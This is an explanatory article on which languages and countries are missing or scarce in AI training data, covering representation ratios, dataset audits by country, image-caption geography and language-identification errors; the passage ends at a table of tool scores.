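# Who is missing from AI training data, and why it matters

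## What does it mean to be missing from training data?

Training data is the text, sound, images or records that a machine learning system learns from. The language models behind current chatbots learn mostly from the public web, which has far more material from some communities than from others. The economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler notes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. A model trained on little material in a language or about a people may serve them badly, and may also describe them wrongly to everyone else.

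The same problem arises with photographs, voice recordings and medical records. It is easiest to study in language, because linguists publish estimates of how many people speak each language, and anyone can compare these with the language's share of the web.

### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text, often part of a word). The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode the spelling, grammar, facts and turns of phrase that recur in the text. Each occurrence of a construction adjusts the parameters,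 so one that occurs a million times influences them far more than one that occurs ten times. If a construction never occurs, the model relies on similar ones, perhaps from a related language or from English.

Developers call this general stage pretraining. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use web pages in bulk. Many take these pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. A later stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, uses far fewer examples. People have typically labelled these, for instance by attaching good answers to questions or marking comments as "abusive" or "harmless".

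A community can be scarce in pretraining data and well represented in post-training data, or the reverse. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, put Korean and Arabic in their top group although Czech and Indonesian each make up more of Common Crawl. They attributed this to the leading AI laboratories' investment in post-training for Korean and Arabic specifically. Pretraining reduced the need for labelled examples in every language, which raised hopes for smaller languages in the late 2010s. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, pointed out that this gain depends on a good supply of raw text. They wrote that the method only makes the "poor poorer" for languages with almost none.

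### Four kinds of absence

A community is most plainly missing when a dataset holds nothing from it. Common Crawl's language table for one 2026 crawl lists Kashmiri, Swati and Cherokee at 0.0000% of pages, the same as the extinct languages Gothic and Sumerian. These figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a machine-generated report on that table. Because the figures are rounded, each language may still have a few pages, but fewer than one in two million. Languages can also be missing from the count itself. The detector used for the table recognises only 160 of more than 7,000 languages, so most have no row.

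A language can also be present in training data but scarce. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) describes collecting the text in Common Crawl written in Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia. Each archive is about 100 terabytes compressed and yielded some 90 megabytes of plain Amharic text. Removing repeated passages left 600 megabytes across all the archives. Since an Ethiopic character normally takes three bytes, that is roughly 200 million characters, or a few hundred novels.

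A model can also learn the wrong things from plentiful text if that text consists of menus and notices copied from page to page, clumsy machine translation, or pages that software has labeled with the wrong language. In one archive, more than half of the Amharic text was repetition. Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* (2025) identifies the combination of poor quality and small quantity as the main reason models underperform for the 97 million speakers of Vietnamese and do even worse for the 1.5 million speakers of Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico.

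Finally, outsiders may write a great deal about a community that publishes little itself. Travellers' photographs, foreign news reports and English encyclopaedia articles could give a model thousands of examples about a region, none of them produced by residents. It therefore helps to distinguish the country a dataset is about (the represented country) from the home country of the institution that made it (the producer country).

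A page count shows when a community is missing from training data or barely present in it. But the count still looks fine when half the pages are bad translations or when foreigners wrote all of them, so it can rise without improving what a model learns about the community.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. Basque has about 750,000 speakers and Tamil about 85 million, yet each accounts for 0.049% of the pages in a 2026 Common Crawl archive, according to Burkert and colleagues. Czech, with 10 million speakers, accounts for 1.15%, more than Arabic, with 370 million. Tagalog has around 80 million speakers but accounts for 0.010%, because Filipinos do much of their writing online in English. The language detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which may explain some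 of the gap in pages per speaker between Tamil and Basque, but no plausible correction would close it.

A language's presence in training data seems to depend more on institutional support than on its number of speakers. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) compared the languages in Common Crawl, a web archive, with their classes in Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. Of the 160 languages in the archive, 100 were classed as both large and "institutional", meaning that schools, governments or media sustain them. Large languages without that support rarely appeared. Resources for a single language also vary by task. For instance, researchers have worked on Bengali translation and sentiment analysis, but *Structural Silence* (2026) finds the language still badly served in programming and education.

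Joshi and colleagues made the best-known attempt to sort languages by their resources. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues, used Wikipedia pages to estimate how much raw text each language had, and grouped the languages into six classes.

| Class | Name | Resources in 2020 | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
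| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Amharic was in class 2 and Bengali in class 3. The scheme predates chatbots and counts every dataset as one unit, whatever its size, so it is a poor guide to how a language stands today. But Joshi and colleagues did establish that the number of speakers predicts little about how much data a language has. They compare two unnamed official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

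### The representation ratio

To call a group underrepresented is to compare it with something. That comparison population is the baseline, and the representation ratio puts the comparison into one number:

representation ratio = the group's share of the data ÷ the group's share of the baseline

A ratio of 1 means the group has its proportional share, and a ratio of 0.1 means it has a tenth of that. Subtracting one share from the other gives the representation gap in percentage points. The ratio is more informative for small groups, because a group can have a hundredth of its proportional share even when the gap is less than one percentage point.

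How overrepresented English appears online depends heavily on the population used as the baseline. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) by W3Techs, a firm that surveys web technology. Ethnologue's 2026 edition lists 372 million native English speakers, about 4.5% of the world's 8.3 billion people, so English's share of websites is 11 times its native speakers' share of the population. *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025), from the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI), gives shares for two wider baselines. English has 14.1% of all speakers, counting first- and second-language speakers together, which lowers the ratio to 3.5, and 15.5% of internet users, which lowers it to 3.2.

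These percentages are easy to misread. OBDILCI counts a bilingual person once for each language, so that the shares of all languages add up to 100%. If we count each person only once, English speakers are 18% of humanity, and the ratio against all speakers becomes 2.8.

Amharic accounts for 0.0046% of Common Crawl's pages, according to a Common Crawl table reproduced by Keenable. *UnifiedCrawl* used a similar figure, 0.0036%, two years earlier. Ethnologue's 2026 edition lists 39 million native speakers and 78 million speakers in all. The share of internet users in the table below is based on the illustrative assumption that one in five Amharic speakers is online.

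| Baseline | English: share of baseline | English: ratio | Amharic: share of baseline | Amharic: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 4.5% | 11 | 0.47% | 0.010 |
| All speakers | 14.1% | 3.5 | 0.74% | 0.006 |
| Internet users | 15.5% | 3.2 | 0.23% | 0.020 |

The choice of baseline moves both languages by a factor of about three. It never brings Amharic anywhere near 1.

Speaker counts are also uncertain. Joshi and colleagues gave Amharic 22 million speakers, while *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, cites 57 million from Ethnologue's 2024 edition. Using the lower count would raise the ratio against all speakers from 0.006 to 0.02. The detector may well miss Amharic pages because of their script, but even if it found only a tenth of them, Amharic would still have only about 6% of its proportional share.

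OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* argues that W3Techs' figure for English is too high because it counts a website with several language versions as English whenever one of them is English. Its example is an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages. English accounts for 25 of the pages, or 40%, but three of the five sites have an English version, so a count that ignores their other languages gives English 60%. OBDILCI proposes dividing by the average number of language versions per site, which it puts at around two on the real web. That would reduce English from half of all websites to about a quarter.

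OBDILCI's own estimate for English is lower still, at 20% of web content, which yields ratios of 1.42 against speakers and 1.30 against internet users. However, OBDILCI infers the amount of content partly from the number of connected speakers, so its method partly builds in a ratio fairly close to 1 against internet users. OBDILCI also reports that a newer project, which examines how websites offer several languages, has confirmed a range of 19 to 26% for English pages.

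For training data, what the crawler collected matters more than what the web contains. English makes up 41% of the pages in the Common Crawl archive that Burkert and colleagues used, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Dividing each language's share of the crawl by Ethnologue's count of its speakers gives more than 400 English pages per speaker for every Amharic page per speaker. This comparison doesn't depend on a world total of speakers, so it avoids the argument over how to count bilinguals.

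### What each baseline assumes about fairness

Choosing a baseline means taking a view of what people are owed. The native-speaker baseline implies that people should find material in the language they grew up with, even if they learned English at school. A baseline of all speakers implies that material in any language a person knows is enough. Half of the people who speak Amharic have another mother tongue, and under this baseline Amharic text counts as material for them.

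Under the internet-user baseline, the data only has to match the people who are already online. In OBDILCI's figures, the ratio for Hindi rises from 0.66 against all speakers to 0.88 against internet users. Most of the apparent shortfall disappears because so many Hindi speakers are offline. This baseline helps identify the cause of a gap, but it is a weak standard of fairness because people who are offline may still encounter an AI system at a clinic, a bank or a government office. For such systems, all speakers is a more defensible baseline.

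A model needs a certain amount of text to learn a language at all, and a small language's proportional share may fall well short of that. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, makes up 0.038% of Common Crawl. That is about 11 times its share of all speakers, a far higher ratio than English has. Yet Burkert and colleagues place Icelandic in their middle group, with Tamil and Basque.

### Concentration and the Gini coefficient

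The representation ratio describes one group at a time. To measure how unevenly a whole dataset is divided among groups, researchers can use the Gini coefficient, which comes from the study of income inequality. It is 0 when every group has the same amount of data and approaches 1 when a single group has nearly all of it.

Suppose four languages with equal numbers of speakers have 70, 20, 8 and 2 pages. The six possible pairs of languages differ by 50, 62, 68, 12, 18 and 6 pages, which add up to 216. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the total is 432. Dividing this by 16, the number of languages squared, gives an average difference of 27. Dividing 27 by twice the mean number of pages, 2 × 25 = 50, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.54.

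Adding four languages that have no pages raises the coefficient from 0.54 to 0.77, although no page has changed. An audit that lists only the languages found in the data will therefore understate the inequality. The coefficient also doesn't show which languages have more pages, so it would still be 0.54 if the languages with 70 pages and 2 pages in the original example traded places. Unless the calculation weights languages by their number of speakers, a perfect score of 0 would require as many pages in Icelandic as in Bengali.

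### Two kinds of harm

One harm of being missing from training data is worse service or worse decisions. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* mentions countless reports of failure, including mistranslated farming and medical advice, even though Meta claims speech recognition in 1,600 languages. A farmer who acts on a bad translation could lose part of a crop. Researchers can measure this harm by comparing error rates between groups of users.

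The other harm is erasure or distortion, in which a community's language and knowledge drop out of view or an outsider's version replaces them. Error rates may not show this harm. If a chatbot answers a Tagalog speaker flawlessly in English, the speaker still has one less occasion to use Tagalog. Joshi and colleagues feared that this would add up, as a lack of technology drew native speakers away from the Left-Behind languages towards the Winners. Distortion can harm people who never use the system. A model trained on foreign accounts of a community will repeat them to employers, teachers and officials elsewhere, and members of the community may never find out what those people were told.

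## How large is the gap?

A country's share of training data is hard to work out from language alone, because a page in English may come from Nigeria, India or Canada, and a photograph has no language. Researchers who count by country look for evidence of location, such as a town named in a caption, a country code in a web address, or a sentence in the paper that introduced a dataset. Most items have no such evidence, so any estimate of a country's share covers only the items whose location could be identified.

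### The first counts by country

This work began with photographs. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images, two free collections that many developers used to train image classifiers. They used web addresses and surrounding text to identify the country of about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. The United States supplied 32% of these, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. They could identify the country for a smaller part of ImageNet, where the American share was about 45%. China supplied about 1% of the identified pictures in each collection and India about 2%, although the two countries had more than a third of the world's people.

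The researchers then asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online of people from their own communities, including bridegrooms. Classifiers trained on the two collections were far less likely to recognise these bridegrooms than the ones in the standard test pictures. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them as chain mail. The workers found their pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have missed the photographs that classifiers handle worst.

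### Counting datasets in research papers

*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count of text datasets by country. It catalogues datasets that language-technology researchers have described in papers. Many of these datasets are labelled for a single task, such as translation or question answering, so they are more relevant to fine-tuning and testing than to pretraining.

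The team started with 119,963 records in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers. They used a small language model to pick out about 20,000 papers that seemed, from their abstracts, to propose a dataset, and a larger model to extract the details from the full texts. When people checked 400 of the extracted records, they found two common mistakes. The model had counted papers that merely reused someone else's dataset, and it had recorded the authors' country instead of the country the data was about. The team tightened the rules and ran the extraction again, which left 13,462 records.

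A record counts as naming a country explicitly only if the paper ties the content, the participants or the sources to that country. Only 2,447 records (18.2%) meet this standard. Some cover several countries, so there are 4,421 links between datasets and countries. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of the links. Of the 197 countries in the catalogue, 121 have ten links or fewer, including 39 that have none.

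The gaps are wider when datasets are counted by task as well as by country. Of the 5,910 possible pairings of 197 countries with 30 tasks, such as Ghana and summarisation, 79.2% have no dataset. Accepting indirect evidence of a dataset's country, such as a dialect specific to Egypt, lowers that share only to 75.0%. Even the typical country with at least ten datasets has data for only 11 of the 30 tasks.

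The automatic count makes the gap look larger than it is. Nwatu and colleagues also built a smaller collection by hand. For 181 datasets that appear in both collections, people had found an explicit country. The automatic method named a country for only 87 of them, so it misses about half of what a careful reader would find, though the countries it named were almost always right. The hand-built collection also draws on sources outside the archive and has explicit datasets for 192 countries. At least 34 of the 39 countries that look blank in the automatic count therefore have some data.

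The empty pairs are harder to explain by missed links. Even if the missed half of the links filled as many new pairs as the found half did, 58% of the pairs would remain empty. That assumption is generous, since many missed links would fall on pairs that already have data.

Missing country labels probably hide some of the concentration in rich countries. English appears in 70.7% of the records without a country label, compared with 49.9% of those with one. If authors are more likely to leave the country out when the data is American or British, the true share of data from those countries is higher than the catalogue's figures.

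### Who makes the datasets

The catalogue records both the country each dataset represents and the country that produced it, which it takes from the authors' institutions. For each country, Nwatu and colleagues calculated what share of the datasets about it had at least one author at an institution there. In 39 of the 62 countries with enough data for a reliable calculation, that share was below half, so most of the datasets about those countries were made entirely by foreign institutions.

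| Represented country | Datasets about it | Share with a home institution |
|---|---|---|
| China | 364 | 74.7% |
| United States | 620 | 59.7% |
| India | 227 | 53.7% |
| Brazil | 70 | 38.6% |
| Nigeria | 37 | 21.6% |
| Russia | 50 | 14.0% |
| Egypt | 55 | 10.9% |

Nigerian institutions took part in 8 of the 37 datasets about Nigeria, and Egyptian institutions in 6 of the 55 about Egypt. The measure is lenient, because one Nigerian co-author on a large foreign team is enough for a dataset to count as locally made.

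Institutions in Nigeria and Egypt also work mostly on data about other countries. Only 28% of the links involving Nigerian institutions are to Nigeria, and 12% of those involving Egyptian institutions are to Egypt. Shared languages may explain part of this, since a dataset of Arabic dialects from ten countries gives an Egyptian co-author ten links, only one of them to Egypt.

An institution's location doesn't reliably show where its researchers are from. Under *AtlasNLP*'s rules, a Nigerian linguist at a German university counts as German. The catalogue itself would count as coming from the United States, Ethiopia and Rwanda, although its contributors also included people from Nigeria, Peru and Romania. When a dataset is produced abroad, people outside the country usually chose what to collect and how to label it. The dataset can still be good, since the foreign team may have hired local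 speakers and worked closely with them.

### Why a language label does not show the country

Dataset catalogues usually list languages but not countries. Language is a fairly good guide to country for Chinese, since 89.2% of the Chinese-language datasets with a known country are about China, but not for languages that colonial powers spread across continents. France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% of the French datasets, although French is an official language in well over a dozen African countries. Brazil and Portugal account for about 69% of the Portuguese datasets, and Angola, Mozambique and all other countries make up the rest. The United States, the United Kingdom and India account for about half of the English datasets.

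A developer who adds French-language data may add nothing about Senegal. Schools, medicines, banks and government offices have different names in Dakar and Paris even when the grammar is the same, but a count by language would record the added data as progress for both Senegal and France.

### Counting words and hours

A catalogue of papers gives a dataset of 500 sentences the same weight as one of 500 million. A team of several dozen researchers instead measured volume, in tokens of text and hours of recordings. They documented by hand nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets from 1990 to 2024, which came from 659 organisations in 67 countries and covered 608 languages. They credited each dataset to the country of the organisation that made it.

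Organisations in Africa and South America account for under 0.2% of the content, though the two continents have almost a quarter of the world's people. Content is attributed to whoever made the dataset, so if an American company records Yoruba speakers in Lagos, the hours count as American.

The same audit found that public datasets include more languages and countries than before, but that measures of relative representation, such as the Gini coefficient, have not improved significantly since 2013. For example, if one group's recordings grow from 10 hours to 100 while everyone else's grow from 10,000 to 100,000, the group has ten times as much data but the same 0.1% share. The extra hours may still make a model work better for that group.

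Common Crawl publishes figures up to March 2026, though they cover only web pages. It assigns pages to continents by national web endings, such as .ng for Nigeria or .br for Brazil. Among the pages that can be placed this way, Africa's share fell from 2.0% in 2013 to 1.3% in 2026. Africa's share of all pages rose from 0.19% to 0.61% over the same period, but the share of pages that can be placed on any continent rose faster, from about 10% to 45%.

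The 2013 figures are an unreliable starting point because the mix of web address endings changed sharply from year to year in the early crawls. The figures from 2019, when the mix had become steadier, suggest a modest gain for South America, whose share of placeable pages went from 5.1% to 6.6%, and almost none for Africa, whose share went from 1.2% to 1.3%. The method cannot compare either continent with the United States, because most websites there end in .com, which doesn't show a location.

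A newer project, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), tried to match more of those pages to a country. It labelled FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two filtered collections of web text for pretraining that together hold 30.9 billion pages. Its program looked for clues anywhere in a page's address, checked them against a table built from earlier crawls, and assigned a country to 25.6% of pages. Among these, the regions with the most pages had more than a hundred times as many as those with the fewest.

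The country labels are rough. Even those in the highest confidence tier matched the country in the page's own code only 41% of the time, and the location of the server 22% of the time. The page count can also overstate how well a country is represented. In about a third of the combinations of language and country that the team studied closely, a single website supplied more than half the pages. In 83 combinations, one site supplied every page, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produced machine-translated text.

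Al Ghussin and colleagues also caught a false gap in their own work. Early versions of their analysis showed the Caribbean as blank because they had used a sample with only about one in fifty of the English pages, and much of the region's material is in English. The gap disappeared when they analyzed the full collection. An audit that samples languages unevenly can make a region look missing when it isn't.

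### Tracing pictures through their captions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and many captions name a place. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used these place names to trace where pictures came from in three large public collections: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They chose 20 everyday subjects, such as houses, roads, kitchens and wedding dresses, and sampled up to a million English captions for each subject in each collection.

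A language model first picked out the place name in a caption. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of the world's places, and the language model used the matches and the rest of the caption to choose a country. This second step helps with names such as Cambridge, a city in both England and Massachusetts. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the subject, such as a photograph of a house's owners when the caption was about the house. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method named were correct, and it found 93% of the countries it should have.

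The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48% of the captions that name a place, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. Measured against world population, the representation ratio is about 9 for the three rich countries, 0.2 for Africa and 0.3 for South America.

A country's position in the ranking closely follows the size of its economy. The rank correlation with gross domestic product (GDP) is 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In Re-LAION, the correlation is only 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users, so having many people online does not by itself mean that a country is mentioned often in the captions. Houses are an exception to the pattern, with a GDP correlation of 0.28.

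Population is an odd baseline for subjects like beaches, since a landlocked country should have few. For eight subjects, Basu and colleagues therefore compared the captions with real-world figures, such as the number of households for houses. They called a country underrepresented if its share of captions was less than two thirds of its real-world share. On average, a third of countries were underrepresented, and for houses almost half were. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often among them.

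More than half of the English captions name no place, but the proportion varies by subject. In Re-LAION, it is 17% for hotels and 83% for kitchens. Hotels want guests to know their location, while a seller of kitchen worktops may have no reason to mention one. The country shares for kitchens are therefore based on the small and probably unusual group of pictures whose captions name a place.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) provide a useful check in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* by tracing captions with a simpler method that matches country names, nationalities and major cities. In five collections, they found almost the same link with GDP (an average rank correlation of 0.78) but quite different country shares. The United States leads DataComp with only 13.55%, and Iceland leads Conceptual Captions with 10.24%, just ahead of the United States. Basu and colleagues found the United States and the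 United Kingdom at the top of both collections.

Some of the difference comes from what each study counted. Nayeem and Rafiei used any caption that pointed to a single country, whatever the picture showed, while the 48% applies to 20 everyday subjects. The link between wealth and visibility seems solid, since it appears under both methods, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### What changes when the captions are in Spanish

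Basu and colleagues machine-translated Re-LAION captions from four other languages into English and repeated the count. The table gives each continent's share of the captions that name a place.

| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 40.9% | 47.4% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
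| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| South America | 1.6% | 26.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

South America's share of pictures is 16 times as high among those with Spanish captions as among those with English captions. The web has many pictures of the continent, but a developer who keeps only English captions discards most of them. Part of the gap therefore comes from how developers select data, which is easier to fix than a shortage of pictures.

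None of these languages increases Africa's share, which stays below 4% in all five and is lower in Spanish than in English. Captions in French, Arabic, Swahili or Portuguese might give a different result, but the researchers did not test them. Adding the languages of rich countries mostly shifts representation from one rich country to another. Nayeem and Rafiei ran a similar comparison on pictures from Wikipedia, with French, German, Spanish and Japanese text. The American share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5%, but the ten largest economies still held 53.5% of the total.

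### More pictures do not guarantee more variety

A country could have thousands of pictures that all look alike. To test for this, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different pictures a set contains. A program measures the similarity of every pair of pictures, puts the results in a matrix, and divides the matrix by the number of pictures. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

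where the λ are the eigenvalues of that matrix, which show how the set divides into groups of similar pictures. Take four photographs, two of them identical shots of a fjord and two identical shots of a street, and suppose the fjord and the street have nothing in common. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. Four identical photographs would score 1, and four completely different ones would score 4.

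Countries with more pictures tend to have more varied ones, but this correlation is weaker than the one between pictures and GDP. The average rank correlation between quantity and variety is 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp. Norway has more pictures than Mexico but less variety, with captions mostly about mountains, views and bridges. Mexico's captions cover a wider range of subjects, but these include the police and migrants, which suggests that a varied set of pictures can still portray a country unfairly.

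The researchers then tested a model trained on such data. They generated 250 pictures of each subject in each country with Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early open image generator trained on images with English captions from the LAION collection. Real pictures scored 2.7 times as high for variety as the generated ones. Most generated pictures looked plausible, in that they resembled some real picture from the same country. But hardly any of the real pictures had a generated counterpart, which means the model produced only a narrow set of scenes. Its pictures of Indian cars mostly showed old and battered ones, although the real photographs showed all sorts. Its pictures of American cars had much less of this problem.

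Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, because the narrowness appeared on every continent, including those with plenty of data. The prompts may also have contributed, because they were very short, such as "photo of a car in India", while people write captions about particular cars in particular settings. The researchers compared the results only with pictures that had short captions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The prompts less easily explain the contrast between Indian and American cars, since they had the same form for both countries.

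### Why the figures differ

The audits disagree about the size of the gap partly because they count different things.

| Audit | What it counts | What decides the country | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nwatu and colleagues | Papers that introduce or extend a dataset | The content, as the paper describes it | The size of a dataset, or data outside one archive |
| Audit of text, speech and video | Tokens and hours | The home of the organisation that made the dataset | Whom the content is about |
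| Basu and colleagues | Captioned pictures | The place named in the caption | Who took the picture, or where unlabelled pictures come from |

Africa's 3.8% of captions and its part of the 0.2% of text, speech and video are therefore compatible. A German tourist's photograph of a road in Kenya adds to Africa's share of captions, while an American archive of African radio adds nothing to Africa's share of recorded hours. If both figures are roughly right, Africa's share of what appears in the data is far larger than African organisations' share of producing it. The results for Nigeria and Egypt support this, but the evidence is indirect because no one has yet measured both shares in a single collection.

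The catalogue of papers is the most useful of these audits for a government deciding what to fund, because it can show that a country has translation data but no speech data. Counts of tokens, hours and pictures are closer measures of what a model learns from, but they are still imperfect because developers discard much of what they collect and repeat the parts they consider best.

### What outsiders cannot check

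All of these audits cover public material. Researchers need the captions to trace them, and a list of the datasets and who made them to count tokens or hours by producer. The leading AI companies release neither for their training data. Basu and colleagues say they could not examine the training data for DALL·E and Imagen, image generators from OpenAI and Google, and they leave open how far their results apply to those models.

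Public collections are probably a fair guide to the web pages in closed datasets, since companies crawl the same web. They are a much poorer guide to the rest of the data. A company may license books and news archives, give some sources extra weight, or pay people in particular countries to write and rate answers. Public archives don't show this kind of spending, which Burkert and colleagues credited for the strong results in Korean and Arabic.

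Testing a finished chatbot cannot show why it knows little about a country such as Chad. The material may never have reached the company, a filter may have removed it, or later training may have made the model less likely to use it. The answers would look much the same in each case, though the remedies differ. A company could answer part of the question without releasing its data. Basu and colleagues have published their code, so the company could run the caption count internally and release only the totals for each country.

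## Why are some communities missing?

A model can learn from a community only if somebody records what its members know and a series of programs then finds the record, recognises its language and keeps it. Some material is lost at every stage. Greenlandic, for example, has official status, about 60,000 speakers and its own publishers, and until recently it had its own Wikipedia, yet very little good Greenlandic text reaches a training set.

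### From speech to the public web

Much of what people know is never written down. A boatbuilder may teach an apprentice by demonstration, and a storyteller may change a story to suit the listeners. Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) argues that popular models favour Western and institutional knowledge over oral traditions and skills that people learn by doing. A researcher can transcribe a story, but the transcript preserves only one version and leaves out the gestures and the occasion.

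People who do write often use a language other than the one they speak at home. Only ten education programmes in Greenland can be completed in Greenlandic alone, according to a minister's answer reported in the newspaper Sermitsiaq (*10 uddannelser kan gennemføres på grønlandsk alene*, 2026). Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes Danish as the language of advancement and notes that public authorities often write legal documents in it. A Greenlander who trained in Danish will probably write professional reports in Danish too. A model may learn facts about Greenland from those reports, but not how to express them in Greenlandic.

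Small languages also have few publishers. Larsen (2026), in *Grønlands bogbranche møder udfordringer*, reports that Lene Therkildsen of Milik Publishing no longer accepts new manuscripts. Therkildsen has been in the business for more than 20 years and wants better conditions for the Greenlandic book trade. Researchers everywhere also have strong reasons to publish in English. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly 98% of scientific papers are in English, including papers by researchers from countries where English is not the native language.

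Older material may exist only on paper or tape. Scanning a page produces a picture, which a language model can't use as text until other software has recognised the letters. That software needs examples of the script and spelling, so a language with little digital text is harder to digitise.

Even digital material may never reach the public web. Web crawlers can't collect a voice message sent in a family chat group, for example. The World Bank points out that poor coverage, high costs and limited digital skills keep people in poorer countries from doing much online. American companies control most of the big social platforms where they do post. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, adds that an active minority of users produces most web content, and that Western, educated and rich populations are overrepresented in that minority.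 *When AI Doesn't Understand You*, an opinion piece in Undark, cites a UNESCO figure that only around 400 languages are fully accessible online.

### What a crawler finds

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links on them to find more, so it can easily miss a local newspaper that few other sites link to, however good its articles are. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) point out that pages often link to translations of themselves. Common Crawl relies on links, so it may find a translation of a page it already has more easily than a page originally written in the translation's language.

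Common Crawl also cuts off very large files. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since, according to a note attached to its blog post *CommonLID* (2026). A scanned book in a single file could easily exceed either limit. Common Crawl is trying to widen its coverage. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the organisation's work increasingly focuses on languages that large web datasets often overlook.

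### Guessing the language

Developers next use language identification software to guess the language of each page and sort the pages into collections. Small errors damage a small language's collection far more than the English one. Suppose one page in 20,000 is in a particular language, which is roughly Amharic's share of Common Crawl. A million pages contain 50 in that language, and a good tool might find 45 of them. If the tool also wrongly assigns 0.006% of all other pages to the language, it adds 60 false matches, and more than half the collection is in the wrong language.

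That error rate is realistic. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the average for GlotLID, a tool with very wide coverage, in tests on 1,351 languages.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier audit, found many collections in a worse state than this. Its 51 volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen of the samples had no correct sentences, and 87, including those 15, had fewer than half correct. Most of the failures came from datasets that pair sentences with their translations, where a sentence also had to match its partner. In the two datasets of plain text, OSCAR and mC4, 20 of 99 samples had fewer than half their sentences correct.

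Developers could easily overlook the problem. In mC4, 72% of sentences were correct when every language counted equally, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by size. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections, so the figure of 87 out of 205 doesn't apply to languages in general. They also didn't speak all the languages they checked and were told to be lenient, which makes the samples without a single correct sentence more striking.

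Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID, a benchmark released in 2026, to test how well language identification tools now work on real web text. Most earlier tests used clean material, such as professionally translated sentences. The team took pages from two Common Crawl archives and an existing multilingual dataset, then asked volunteers to highlight the lines written in languages they knew. After cleaning, the benchmark had 373,230 lines in 109 languages, though 31 of these languages had 100 lines or fewer.

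The researchers scored eight tools using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of lines labelled as, say, Hausa that really are Hausa, and recall is the share of Hausa lines that the tool labels correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A tool that finds 90% of the Hausa lines, but is right about only half of the lines it labels as Hausa, scores 64 out of 100. The table gives each tool's average score across languages. The last column is lower because a tool scores zero for any language it does not cover.

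| Tool | Languages covered, of 109 | F1, covered languages | F1, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

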